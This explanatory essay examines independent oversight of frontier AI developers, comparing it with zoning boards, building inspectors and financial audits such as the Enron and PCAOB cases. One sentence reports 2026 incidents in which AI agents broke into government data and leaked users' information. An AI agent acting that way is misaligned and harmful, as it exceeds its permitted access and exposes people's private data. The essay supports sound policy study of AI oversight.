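# Independent Oversight of AI Built by Private Companies: The Zoning-Board Comparison and Its Limits

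## What outside oversight of AI companies is, and why people propose it

Third-party oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the checking of a company's AI by people who neither work for the company nor buy from it. Other fields have long had similar checks. Accountants audit a company's books, and a local zoning board rules on the plans for a house before anyone builds it. In AI the practice is young and mostly voluntary. A few private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. These companies largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of firms.

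### How a frontier model reaches the public

The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The company first gathers huge amounts of text and computer code, and often images. Then, in pretraining, software running on thousands of specialized chips repeatedly adjusts the weights for weeks or months so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but follows instructions badly. Further training with worked examples, human ratings and automatically graded tasks makes it follow instructions, carry out longer jobs and refuse some dangerous requests.

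Staff test versions of the model during development. They measure its abilities, look for dangerous ones such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons, and try to break its safeguards. Employees may already be using the model in their own work by then. Managers decide whether to release it and with what restrictions. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API). These companies continue to monitor for misuse and update the model after release. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterward.

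Members of the public can ask the released model questions and read what the company publishes about it. They cannot see the training data, earlier versions, unpublished test results, the company's internal use of unreleased models, or the discussion that led to the release. Kalkar and colleagues call this upstream information. They add that developers lack some information too. Downstream information, about what happens once an employer or a public agency uses the model, is available only from those organizations, and often nobody collects it.

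How much an outside auditor can learn depends on how much access the company gives. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) describes seven levels of access to an algorithm. They range from "process access", where the auditor observes the system only indirectly, to "white-box" access, where the company discloses every detail of the model. Audit reports become less detailed and less accurate as access decreases. The paper's table pairs white-box access with internal auditing and the lower levels with external auditing, which could make it harder for outsiders to catch what insiders miss.

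### Kinds of reviewer and kinds of check

Three kinds of reviewer can check a product. In internal review, the maker's own staff check it, as when a bakery's manager checks the temperature of the ovens. In customer review, the buyer checks it, as when a supermarket inspects the bakery before stocking its bread. In third-party review, the checker belongs to neither side, like the city's food-safety officer. For AI, the counterparts would be a company's own safety team, a bank that tests a model before buying it, and a nonprofit or government institute that tests the model for the public's benefit. A third party may still take money from the company it checks, so a reviewer who works for a separate organization is not necessarily financially independent.

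The checks themselves also differ:

| Check | What it is | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A comparison of claims or practices with a stated standard, ending in a reported conclusion | An accountant checks a charity's books against accounting rules and signs an opinion |
| Evaluation | A test of what something can do or tends to do, whether or not a standard exists to judge the result | A consumer magazine measures how quickly cars stop |
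| Inspection | A first-hand look at premises, equipment or records, usually by someone with a right of entry | A health officer opens the refrigerators in a restaurant kitchen |
| Licence | Permission that a person or firm must obtain before an activity may begin | A driving licence |

Much confusion in debates about AI comes from treating an evaluation as an audit. An evaluator can establish that a model completes a certain hacking task in half of all attempts, but deciding whether that is too often requires a standard, which somebody has to write. Koshiyama and colleagues make the same distinction between assessment, or examining how an algorithm behaves, and assurance, or declaring that it meets standards set beforehand.

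### The argument for checking from outside

The first reason people propose outside oversight is that an auditor can learn things about an AI system that customers can't. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary regional insurer that uses AI to set premiums and advertises "the fairest rates possible". When customers in some places complain of high prices, an auditor builds a set of test applications and confirms that people in certain parts of town consistently get worse offers. A patient outsider might have done the same, but the auditor also has access to the insurer's systems and can find the cause, which no customer could have done. The cause is old data from a time when many young drivers lived in those areas and reported more accidents. The auditor draws up a remedy, and later audits monitor it.

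A company earns money and standing by releasing a model, and a delay may let a rival take the lead. The people who hold the evidence about its safety therefore benefit from a reassuring reading of it, even when they are honest. Other high-risk industries respond by separating those who assess risk from those who decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle severe risks, and found little of this separation. Microsoft scored highest for committing to an independent internal audit, with 50%; Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%. Some promises of outside review were firmer, with G42 scoring 90% and Anthropic 75%, but other companies promised it only "as deemed appropriate" or limited it to security. These scores cover only what the companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less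 than it wrote.

People also propose outside oversight because AI companies do not bear all the harm their mistakes cause, and so have less reason to avoid them. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, pointed out in a *Science Friday* radio interview, *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?* (2017), that most software contracts contain "hold harmless" terms, which free the developer from liability for failures. Harm also reaches people who signed no contract. Farley and Lansang recount how Microsoft's news service republished a *Guardian* story about a woman's death in 2023 and placed beside it an automatically generated poll asking readers to guess the cause. The *Guardian* complained of damage to its reputation, and Microsoft switched off such polls for all news articles. Kalkar and colleagues cite larger incidents in 2026, in which AI agents broke into government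 data and leaked users' information.

Together, these steps give good grounds for not taking a company's word as final, but they do not show that an outsider's word would be more reliable. The outsider also needs access, skill and independence from the company's interests, and any of these may be lacking. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that nondisclosure agreements, financial conflicts and competition for business may compromise auditors whom technology companies hire. The pool of qualified evaluators is also small, and Kalkar and colleagues report that it overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and contractors, so reviewers may share the views of the people they review about which dangers matter.

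The argument also does not by itself favour private checkers over civil servants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) prefers third-party auditors, arguing that governments seldom conduct audits themselves and are better at setting standards and punishing violations. It also cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers even if development slowed as a result. The poll shows broad support for independent standards but gives little evidence about which design people would accept.

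Legislators are already choosing designs for outside oversight. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits starting in 2028. A California law of September 2026 lets "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that check AI systems against set criteria, apply for state recognition, but does not require developers to use one.

### The argument against

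Outside checks require money and skilled labour. Some of the cost recurs because a finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators reassess each updated version, but would limit the expense by checking selectively. If a model both screens job applicants and drafts emails, for example, only the screening may justify an independent review. Farley and Lansang argue that auditing could even speed up the technology by winning public trust, though this is a forecast about an industry that barely exists yet.

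A second worry is that an assessor who can see weights, training methods and security arrangements could leak them, or that a thief could steal them from the assessor. Confidentiality agreements reduce this risk, as do controlled rooms or computers where visitors can read material without copying it. But a company can also use rules that protect trade secrets to hide an embarrassing result, unless somebody other than the company decides what counts as a secret.

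Delay matters most to a company racing competitors, but users also lose when a useful product arrives late. A very short review reduces the delay but makes the review worse. Kalkar and colleagues describe "razor-thin" deadlines from developers as one obstacle to confident outside assessment.

False reassurance is the most serious objection, to my mind's eye of any careful regulator, because it turns the remedy into a hazard.

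Even oversight that works can bring costs, leaks and delay, but oversight that fails leaves the danger in place and persuades people to stop looking for it. Kalkar and colleagues, quoting a survey of the field, describe an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". They want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding documents.

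### Shneiderman's safety board

Shneiderman made one of the early proposals for such oversight in a November 2016 opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The article predates today's chatbots and concerns algorithms in general, including those that decide on loans or steer vehicles. It calls for a National Algorithms Safety Board. Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*, which reports on a lecture Shneiderman gave in London, describes the board as an independent third party that would review programs, disclose how they work, investigate failures and inform the public.

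Shneiderman distinguishes three forms of oversight by when they happen. In planning oversight, reviewers examine an algorithm before anyone uses it. Continuous monitoring follows a system while it runs, and Shneiderman's example is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which supervises banks as they operate. Retrospective analysis takes place after a disaster. Its model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, publishes its findings and recommends improvements. Congress made the NTSB independent of other agencies and funds it separately because it often has to investigate their work.

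*Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), the slides for a talk on the PNAS article in London that May, lists zoning boards among existing kinds of oversight. It also lists planning commissions, environmental impact statements, and the external audits that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, requires of companies. Shneiderman made the comparison most fully ten days later, in the Science Friday interview, saying that reviewers could examine widely used and potentially damaging algorithms beforehand, "like zoning boards review house plans before they're built". A building inspector then visits the finished house and certifies it for occupation. Shneiderman expected the equivalent of building codes for algorithms to take a decade or more.

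Accountants are more prominent than zoning boards in Shneiderman's later work on "human-centered AI", his term for systems that combine high levels of automation and human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (February 2020) names the accounting firms KPMG, Ernst & Young, Deloitte and PwC among the independent bodies that could make AI trustworthy, along with insurers, professional organizations and government agencies. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (October 2020) lists fifteen recommendations, the twelfth of which is that accounting firms conduct external audits. Neither mentions zoning boards. The book *Human-Centered AI* (2022) returns to the three forms of oversight and, according to a review by the computer scientist Ron Baecker, suggests adapting the principles of financial audits.

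The change of comparison matters because a zoning board can stop a building before it is built, while an accountant reports on what a company has already done. In the interview, Shneiderman called the NTSB an investigative body and said that people usually regard planning oversight as regulation. Asked whether the proposed board would have any enforcement power, he suggested the power to subpoena evidence but left open whether its recommendations would be binding. A National Algorithms Safety Board could therefore be either a licensing authority or a team of accident investigators.

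### Seven questions

Arrangements for outside oversight that go by the same name can differ on every point that decides whether they work. Seven questions bring out the differences:

1. Who decides? It may be a public board, a private firm or, once the outsiders have given their advice, the company itself.
2. By what written standard? A zoning board has a code to apply. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues note, state and federal authorities have yet to settle on common criteria.
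3. At what stage does the check take place: before training, before release, during use or after an accident?
4. With what access? An assessor may see only the released model, or may also see training records, unreleased versions and the staff who made them.
5. At whose expense? The company can choose and pay its own checker, or, as *Outsider Oversight* recommends, a regulator can make the choice or a central fund can pay.
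6. With what power to refuse? Some checkers can block a release, and others can only object to it.
7. How openly? The findings may go to the public in full, in a version from which the company has removed confidential material, or to the company alone.

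## Zoning boards: how they work and how far the comparison carries

A zoning board decides whether an owner may build or use property in a way that the local zoning code does not freely allow. This job is narrower than the one in Shneiderman's comparison, where boards review house plans in general. In many American cities, most plans never reach a board because a city employee finds that they conform to the code and issues a permit. Much of what AI overseers could learn from zoning boards therefore depends on first having a code and somebody to apply it.

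### Who writes the code and who applies it

A zoning code divides a city into districts. Within a district, every plot comes under the same rules about what people may do there and how large a building may be. New York City adopted the first comprehensive American code in 1916, and ten years later the US Department of Commerce published a model law to encourage states to let their cities do the same. Usually the city council or another elected body enacts the code and amends it. (In Boston an appointed Zoning Commission adopts the amendments, mostly at the request of the city's planning department.)

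An owner whose plans meet the code can build "by right", meaning officials have no discretion to refuse. In designated parts of Seattle, developers can put up buildings of 400 or more homes without a variance, although volunteers review the design separately.

Owners whose plans do not meet the zoning code have three options. For some uses, perhaps a nursery school on a residential street, the code allows a special permit if the board finds that the applicant meets the listed conditions. Owners can also ask the council to rezone the land, which changes the law, or ask the board for a variance, which excuses one plot from part of the existing law. The board also hears appeals from people who think an official has misread the code, including neighbours who object to a permit.

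In *Decoding Land Use Discretion* (2025), the law professor John Infranca traces the reasoning behind variances to Edward Bassett, who headed the committee that drafted New York's code. A general code will sometimes make an oddly shaped plot useless, and Bassett expected courts to object when it did. The board was to be a safety valve, granting exceptions in such cases. Bassett accepted that boards would sometimes decide wrongly, but thought this mattered less than the arbitrariness of a code without exceptions.

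### One variance request

The Boston Zoning Board of Appeal's *Rules and Regulations* (2026) describe the procedure in enough detail to follow an imaginary request through it. Suppose the code requires a building to stand at least ten feet from the edge of its plot on each side, a distance called a setback. Most plots on the street are 50 feet wide, so their owners can build houses up to 30 feet wide. One owner has an empty plot only 30 feet wide, which leaves ten feet for a house. The owner submits plans for a house 18 feet wide, with six feet on either side.

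A plans examiner in the city's Inspectional Services Department compares the drawings with the code and sends a refusal letter that names the provision they violate. The owner can redesign the house or appeal to the board within 45 days, which costs $150. Before the hearing, the owner must meet the neighbours and local associations in a process organized by the mayor's office, and may change the plans in response. Any new drawings go back to the plans examiner, because the board reviews only drawings that the department has stamped.

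At least 20 days before the hearing, the city mails a notice to the owners of affected property and advertises in a newspaper. The hearing is public, and the city records it. The owner presents the plans, board members ask questions, and then elected officials and members of the public may speak. A neighbour complains that the new windows would give a direct view into her kitchen.

Members must then apply the legal test for a variance, and the owner must satisfy every part of it. Special circumstances must affect this plot but not the neighbourhood in general, and they must cause the code to deprive the owner of reasonable use of the land. The narrow plot probably qualifies, since few people could live in a house ten feet wide and the owners of 50-foot plots do not have the problem. If every plot on the street were 30 feet wide, the request should fail, because the problem would be with the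 code, which should be amended instead. The owner must also show substantial hardship, and the board may grant only the smallest variance that relieves it. It might decide that a house 16 feet wide is enough and allow setbacks of seven feet instead of six. The variance must also fit the general purpose of the code and not harm the neighbourhood or the public.

Five of the seven members must vote in favour. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and if fewer than seven members attend, the owner may ask for a later date. In this case, five members approve the seven-foot setbacks on condition that the windows facing the kitchen have frosted glass. Within 90 days, the board files a written decision with its reasons, its conditions and each member's vote. If the owner has a lawyer, that lawyer writes the first draft of the decision and a city lawyer reviews it.

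The neighbour, or anyone else the decision injures, then has 20 days to appeal to a court. The court establishes the facts for itself and can annul the decision if the board exceeded its authority. If nobody appeals, the plans examiner resumes work on the permit, which the owner needs in addition to the variance before digging can start. If the board had denied the request, the city could not have issued the permit, and the owner would normally have had to wait a year before resubmitting the same proposal.

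### What boards do in practice

David Auspitz owned a delicatessen in Philadelphia and chaired the city's zoning board. At one hearing, a neighbour opposing a variance for a building with a rodent problem said that variances were for hardships. Auspitz told her that she had bad information and should "stick to rats", but she had stated the law correctly.

Infranca, who tells this story, also collected figures on variances from the largest American cities with zoning. These are some of the results for 2019, which for some cities means a fiscal year:

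| City | Applications | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| San Francisco | 170 | 101 | 59% |
| Charlotte | 99 | 65 | 66% |
| Chicago | 505 | 357 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 82 | 65 | 79% |
| Boston | 1,096 | 948 | 86% |

Boards vote no even less often than these shares suggest, because the applications include those that owners withdrew. Of the fifteen requests that New York's board did not approve that year, it denied one and owners withdrew the rest. Charlotte's board granted 65 of the 67 requests it ruled on. The number of applications differs so much between cities largely because their codes differ. Most new buildings in New York conform to the code, while in Boston an owner can build almost nothing without an exception.

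A board that approves most requests may still be following the law, since lawyers may talk owners out of hopeless applications and owners who expect to lose may withdraw. Studies that compare decisions with the legal test are more informative than approval rates. In 1962 Jesse Dukeminier and Clyde Stapleton examined 51 requests in Lexington and the surrounding county in Kentucky. The board had granted 88% of them, but Dukeminier and Stapleton judged that only 40% met the legal requirements. In *Variances*, Infranca and Farr (2023) studied 177 cases in Boston. The board decided 154 on their merits and granted 137 of those, or 89%. Few if any of the decisions discussed whether the applicant's hardship was unusual or substantial. Infranca and Farr concluded that members were swayed instead by a wish to help the applicant, a willingness to allow whatever suited the neighbourhood, and their own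 views on policy.

Written reasons were supposed to prevent this, but Boston's decisions mostly repeat the words of the legal test and declare that the applicant has met it. Letting the applicant's lawyer write the draft saves a busy board time but is unlikely to improve the reasons. Some cities do much better. Portland, Oregon, for example, publishes decisions that explain how the proposal meets each criterion, while other cities announce only the result.

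Part of the explanation may be who sits on the boards. Early supporters of zoning expected experts to serve on them. New York requires a planner, an engineer and an architect, each with at least ten years' experience, but many boards have no members trained in law or planning. The legal scholar Carol Rose defended lay boards, arguing that a test such as "unnecessary hardship" requires no particular expertise and that fair-minded citizens can settle quarrels between neighbours. Infranca replies that the decisions affect more than the neighbours, because hundreds of them together determine how much housing a city gets, and the people who need that housing are seldom at the hearing.

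Courts correct few of zoning boards' errors. John Reps, a planning scholar, observed in 1955 that only flagrant abuses with a good deal of money at stake reached a judge, and appeals are still rare. Judges usually defer to the board, and when they object, the board may not change its practices. A Massachusetts court complained in 2005 that more than 75 years of judicial warnings had not substantially improved the fact-finding of Boston's board.

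Whether this leniency does harm is less certain. A law firm that reviewed Boston's board for the city in 2020 concluded that applying the variance test faithfully would probably halt development there. The board was, in a way, compensating for a code that forbade too much. But Infranca argues in the opinion article *Zoning variances are out of control in Boston* that easy variances let the city put off reforming the code, while applicants pay for delays and cannot predict the outcome. The planning scholar Michael Manville adds that a city that bargains over exceptions has a reason to keep its rules stricter than necessary, so that it has something to trade.

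### Expertise and conflict of interest in Boston

Boston also shows how hard it is to put experts on a board without bringing in their interests. The City of Boston's *Zoning Board of Appeals legislation* (2022) reproduces a 1994 state law that sets the board's membership. The mayor appoints the seven members and the city council confirms them. The mayor must choose four from nominees of the property and building industries, one each from the Greater Boston Real Estate Board, the Boston Society of Architects, a group of contractors' associations, and the Building Trades Council, which represents construction unions. Two more members come from neighbourhood organizations, and the mayor chooses the last freely.

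These members know things that a delicatessen owner might not. The architect studies the plans before the hearing, checks that they are accurate and complete, answers colleagues' technical questions, and stamps the version that the board approves. Nominees listed in Banker & Tradesman, a property newspaper, included an executive vice president of the property company Colliers for the real-estate seat and the co-founder of an architecture studio for the architect's seat. People like these can often tell when a developer is exaggerating, but they also earn their living in an industry that benefits when the board approves projects.

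The five-vote rule limits the industry's influence. The industry's four members cannot approve a project alone, and the other three can block one if they vote together. But the rule does not address a member's interest in a particular project. Planetizen, an urban planning news site, summarized a *Boston Globe* investigation of the board that featured a six-unit development in the Dorchester neighbourhood. The project failed on its first attempt. A consultant to the project then joined the board, which later approved it despite opposition from neighbours. The consultant did not take part in that vote, but the consultant's firm later handled the sale of the homes. The *Globe* found that members regularly had to step aside from cases. Federal prosecutors were also investigating the board at the time, and a City Hall employee had pleaded guilty to taking a bribe to influence a zoning vote.

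In February 2020 Mayor Martin Walsh tightened the rules. Members must now disclose business interests likely to come before the board and file a financial statement every year. They may not hear a case about a property that they owned or were paid to work on during the previous five years. They also may not do business connected with a project for two years after voting on it. The two-year rule, as the Boston Zoning Board of Appeal words it, would not have applied to the Dorchester consultant, who did not vote. When a real-estate nominee steps aside, the replacement by law is an alternate nominated by the same group, so recusal removes one member's personal interest but not the industry's.

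A later mayor, Michelle Wu, had proposed going further and choosing members for their knowledge of planning and climate change instead of reserving seats for interest groups. But *Zoning Board of Appeals Overhaul One Step Toward Approval Process Reform* (Brasuell, 2022) reported that Wu still had to follow the old formula when making new appointments. The formula is still in the board's rules of September 2026.

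A board for frontier AI would face a worse version of this problem, because few people are qualified to evaluate these systems and many of them work for the companies as staff or contractors. Boston's disclosure rules and waiting periods would be worth copying, preferably with alternates from outside the industry.

### Where the comparison holds

The zoning comparison is most useful on timing. When a city refuses a plan, the owner loses some design work and some months. Tearing down a finished building costs far more, so officials have good reason to avoid ordering it. Likewise, a company that has already trained a model, and perhaps promised it to customers, will resist a refusal more strongly than one that has only a plan. Builders also have to wait for an answer because they cannot lawfully start without a permit. Most outside evaluators of AI cannot make a company wait, although the US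 government exercised something close to that power in 2026. Even in zoning, the power is weaker once a permit has been issued. In Boston, construction can continue while a neighbour challenges the permit, unless the Inspectional Services Department stops it.

The payment arrangement is also worth having. An applicant in Boston pays a fee set by the city and has no say in who hears the case. The city pays members the same daily amount, which the 1994 law set at $200, whether they approve or refuse.

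Zoning law gives a hearing to the people a building will affect. This is possible because the effects are mostly local, so the city can find the owners of nearby property on the tax list and write to them. No official could compile such a list for an AI model that millions of people use, and some of the people it harms may never have used it. Patients' groups, trade unions or security specialists could speak for them, but somebody would have to decide which groups to invite. Hearings are unrepresentative even when the list is easy to make. The political scientists Katherine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied meetings about new development in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns. They found that participants were more likely than other residents to be older, to be male, to own their homes and to have lived in the area for a long time.

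Openness would also be harder for AI. A neighbour can read the drawings the board will vote on. An AI company would want to keep much of the equivalent material secret, sometimes with good reason, such as when a test describes how to break into a computer network. A public hearing on a frontier model would have to rely partly on summaries, so the company's opponents would be arguing about evidence they had not seen.

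The zoning record suggests that requiring written reasons achieves little unless somebody checks their content. Infranca recommends requiring applicants to explain on a form how they meet each criterion, and publishing every decision. Somerville, next to Boston, does both, and Infranca and Farr found its decisions more substantive than those of the other places they studied. Evidence from one city isn't enough to establish that the form or the publication made the difference. Still, both are inexpensive, and a reviewer of AI models could adopt them without waiting for a law.

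### Where it breaks down

The imaginary Boston case depended on one number, ten feet, which other people had set before the owner applied. AI has few such numbers, and *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) finds that people use even the terms "oversight" and "control" in unclear and inconsistent senses. For many questions about frontier models, the nearest thing to a zoning code is the safety framework that each company has written for itself. Because a company can write rules that fit its own plans, it would seldom need the equivalent of a variance.

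A board without a code would have to invent a standard for each case. No company could build by right, because no rule would identify which models were safe enough to skip the hearing. The result might resemble Boston, where the board has a heavy caseload and gives little explanation for its decisions. Infranca also argues that discretionary systems favour applicants who appear often and know the people involved. Frontier AI would have only a handful of applicants, all of whom would appear often.

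A board can still start work before its code is mature. The early zoning codes were crude, and their drafters added variances partly for that reason. A short, crude code for frontier models, with a board to hear exceptions, could be a reasonable start if officials used the exceptions to improve the code. Denver has done roughly that with zoning. A report in 2022 found that 88 of the previous year's 125 variance cases concerned fairly minor exceptions to setback rules. The city then replaced the hardship test with a list of circumstances that justify a variance, such as affordable housing. The evidence that this works better is so far anecdotal.

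A harder problem for the comparison is that a company's plan for training a model does not specify what the model will be able to do. A drawing that puts a wall seven feet from the boundary shows the board where the wall will be, and anyone with a tape measure can check afterwards. A training plan specifies the data, the computing power and the method, but the model's abilities develop during training, and the company discovers many of them by testing the result. A board that met before training could rule on what was in the plan, for example by requiring the company to leave certain material out of the data, guard the weights against theft, or pause for tests at agreed points. But it could not know whether it was approving a model that can break into computer networks.

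Zoning boards also make uncertain predictions. Before granting a special permit, Boston's board must find that the use will create no nuisance and no serious hazard to traffic, which it cannot determine from drawings. But zoning boards have more experience to draw on than overseers of AI would. Planners have seen many restaurants open, whereas a new frontier model may do things that no earlier model could.

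A building also stays in one place. The board approves one set of drawings for one plot, and its conditions bind the owner for as long as the permit lasts. If the owner breaks them, the city can find the building and revoke the permit. A company, by contrast, can run thousands of copies of a model at once, adjust it after release, and sell it to both a hospital and a video-game studio. Once the weights are public, other people can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, whatever the board decides. An AI board would need a rule for which changes require a new review. Boston requires every revision to a drawing to go back to the examiner, which would be very demanding for a product that its maker changes every few weeks.

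Bassett's defence of the variance is also weaker for AI. Zoning could tolerate an occasional wrong decision because a badly placed house mostly harms one street. If a board wrongly approved a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the harm would reach much further, and that one mistake might outweigh all the inconvenience that exceptions had ever relieved. For dangers of that size, a few strict rules that no board could waive would make more sense, with variances kept for lesser matters.

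### The building inspector as an alternative

The building inspector, whom Shneiderman mentioned in the Science Friday interview, is a better comparison than the zoning board for judging a model's abilities. The inspector examines the finished building before anyone moves in, just as testers can examine a trained model before release. Inspectors also commonly visit during construction to see the foundations or wiring before concrete or plaster covers them. Checks at several points in training could serve the same purpose, and would matter most where a company's own staff begin using a model long before the public does.

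The inspector needs a code just as the board does, but has an easier job than an AI evaluator. An inspector can check whether wiring meets the electrical rules, while an evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than that it lacks one. Infranca's evidence concerns boards, so it gives no reason to assume that inspectors follow their rules more faithfully. An inspector would also be the wrong person to decide whether a hospital may use a model that fails one requirement but might save lives. A board that hears the people affected and explains its decisions is better suited to judge such a request for an exception.

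The inspector's certificate covers the house only as it stood on the day of the visit. An owner who later takes out a supporting wall needs a new permit and another inspection. An AI company that retrained its model would also need a new permit and inspection, perhaps several times a year, and the inspector would have to rely on the company to report the change or be able to detect it from outside.

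## Audits of company accounts, and an experiment on who pays the auditor

Companies that sell shares to the public must hire an outside accounting firm to audit their accounts every year, however good last year's result was. *Frontier AI Auditing* traces the modern practice to the nineteenth century, when investors were sending large sums across borders, notably to build American railroads. Accountants have therefore had well over a century to work out procedures that AI evaluators are only beginning to develop. Even so, some of accounting's worst failures involved auditors who did not want to lose a client.

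### How an audit works

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and the auditor checks them. Suppose a bicycle maker reports that it holds unsold bicycles worth $4 million. That figure contains several claims, which auditors call assertions: the bicycles exist, the company owns them, the list is complete, and $4 million is the right value. Each claim needs its own evidence. Counting the bicycles in the warehouse shows that they exist, but some may belong to a shop that has already paid for them, and others may be so out of fashion that they will sell for less than they cost to make.

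Accounting standards determine how to value them. American companies follow generally accepted accounting principles, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body recognized by the SEC, writes. Most other countries use international standards. Under both, a company must generally value unsold goods at their cost or at what it can sell them for, whichever is lower. If 1,000 of the bicycles cost $400 each to make and now sell for $300, the company must reduce their value by $100,000 and report that as a loss, even if its managers believe the fashion will return.

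Before testing anything, the auditor decides how large an error would have to be to affect an investor's decisions. This threshold is called materiality, and a common starting point is 5% of profit before tax. If the bicycle maker earned $2 million before tax, the threshold is $100,000, which makes the unfashionable bicycles material but not a missing $300 invoice. A smaller error can still matter if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a bribe. Because small errors add up, auditors plan their individual tests around a lower figure than the overall threshold.

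Auditors don't have time to check every transaction, so they test samples. The bicycle maker has sent thousands of invoices to shops. The auditor might pick the 20 largest and another 40 at random, ask those shops directly what they owe, and look for proof of delivery. If the random invoices overstate sales by 2% on average, the auditor assumes that the untested ones do too. If the projected error comes near the threshold, the auditor tests more invoices. The auditor also examines internal controls, the company's own safeguards against error and theft, such as a rule that the person who adds a supplier to the payment system cannot also approve payments to it. If the controls are strong, the auditor can test fewer transactions.

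At the end, the auditor signs one of four opinions:

| Opinion | Meaning | How the bicycle maker might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The managers record the $100,000 loss |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated problem | The managers refuse to record the loss, but the rest is right |
| Adverse | Errors are so widespread that the accounts mislead | The company has invented many of its sales |
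| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks the evidence to form an opinion | A fire has destroyed the sales records |

The SEC generally accepts only accounts with a clean opinion from an auditor, so managers usually correct their accounts when an auditor threatens to withhold one. A clean opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes an "expectations gap" between this and the public's belief that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. It also compares a system card, the document in which a company describes a new model and its safety tests, to a set of accounts, because the company's own staff write both. It compares the company's safeguards to internal controls.

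### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American rules have long barred auditors from owning shares in a client or taking a fee that depends on the audit's result. Until 2002, however, auditors could sell the client many kinds of consulting, and the managers whose figures they checked often largely decided whether to hire or dismiss them.

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, hid debts in partnerships, some run by its own chief financial officer, and recorded profits on deals that were in effect with itself. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and gave the accounts clean opinions year after year. In November 2001 Enron admitted overstating its profits by almost $600 million since 1997, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

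*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Enron had been paying Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. The audit team could therefore have to check arrangements its own colleagues had helped design, and a dispute over the accounts put both fees at risk. Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and in early 2001 Andersen removed him from work on Enron.

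In theory, a firm like Andersen should have been hard to corrupt, since it had thousands of clients and its reputation was worth more than any one of them. But the partner in charge of an audit may depend on a single client for income and standing even if the firm does not. Andersen did eventually suffer for losing its reputation. Its staff destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm, which had once employed about 85,000 people, had almost disappeared.

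Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The act bars auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets the fee, and a new partner must take charge of the audit after five years. Chief executives must personally certify the accounts and can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones. The auditors of larger companies must give an opinion on internal controls.

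The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms, and can fine or ban them. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies, based on their market value. The SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. Audit firms therefore cannot choose who inspects them, although the companies they audit still pay them.

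Auditors still miss large frauds. Wirecard, a German payments company that Sarbanes-Oxley did not cover, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had given it clean opinions for years. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that AI auditors must either say openly that they are not looking for certain kinds of deception or obtain unusually deep access.

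### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits at least 100 public companies, and otherwise at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, reopen the files, and ask whether the auditor had enough evidence to support the opinion. If not, they list the audit in Part I.A of a public report. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such deficiencies at the six largest firms:

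| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The first four firms, the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market's value. Their combined rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

These figures probably overstate how common deficiencies are across all audits, because inspectors mostly select audits they consider risky. A deficiency also does not mean the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on KPMG, which had 8 deficient audits out of 64. An auditor can skip necessary work and still be right about the accounts if the managers were honest. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents audit firms, counts only one corrected set of accounts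 among the 312 audits inspected at the six firms.

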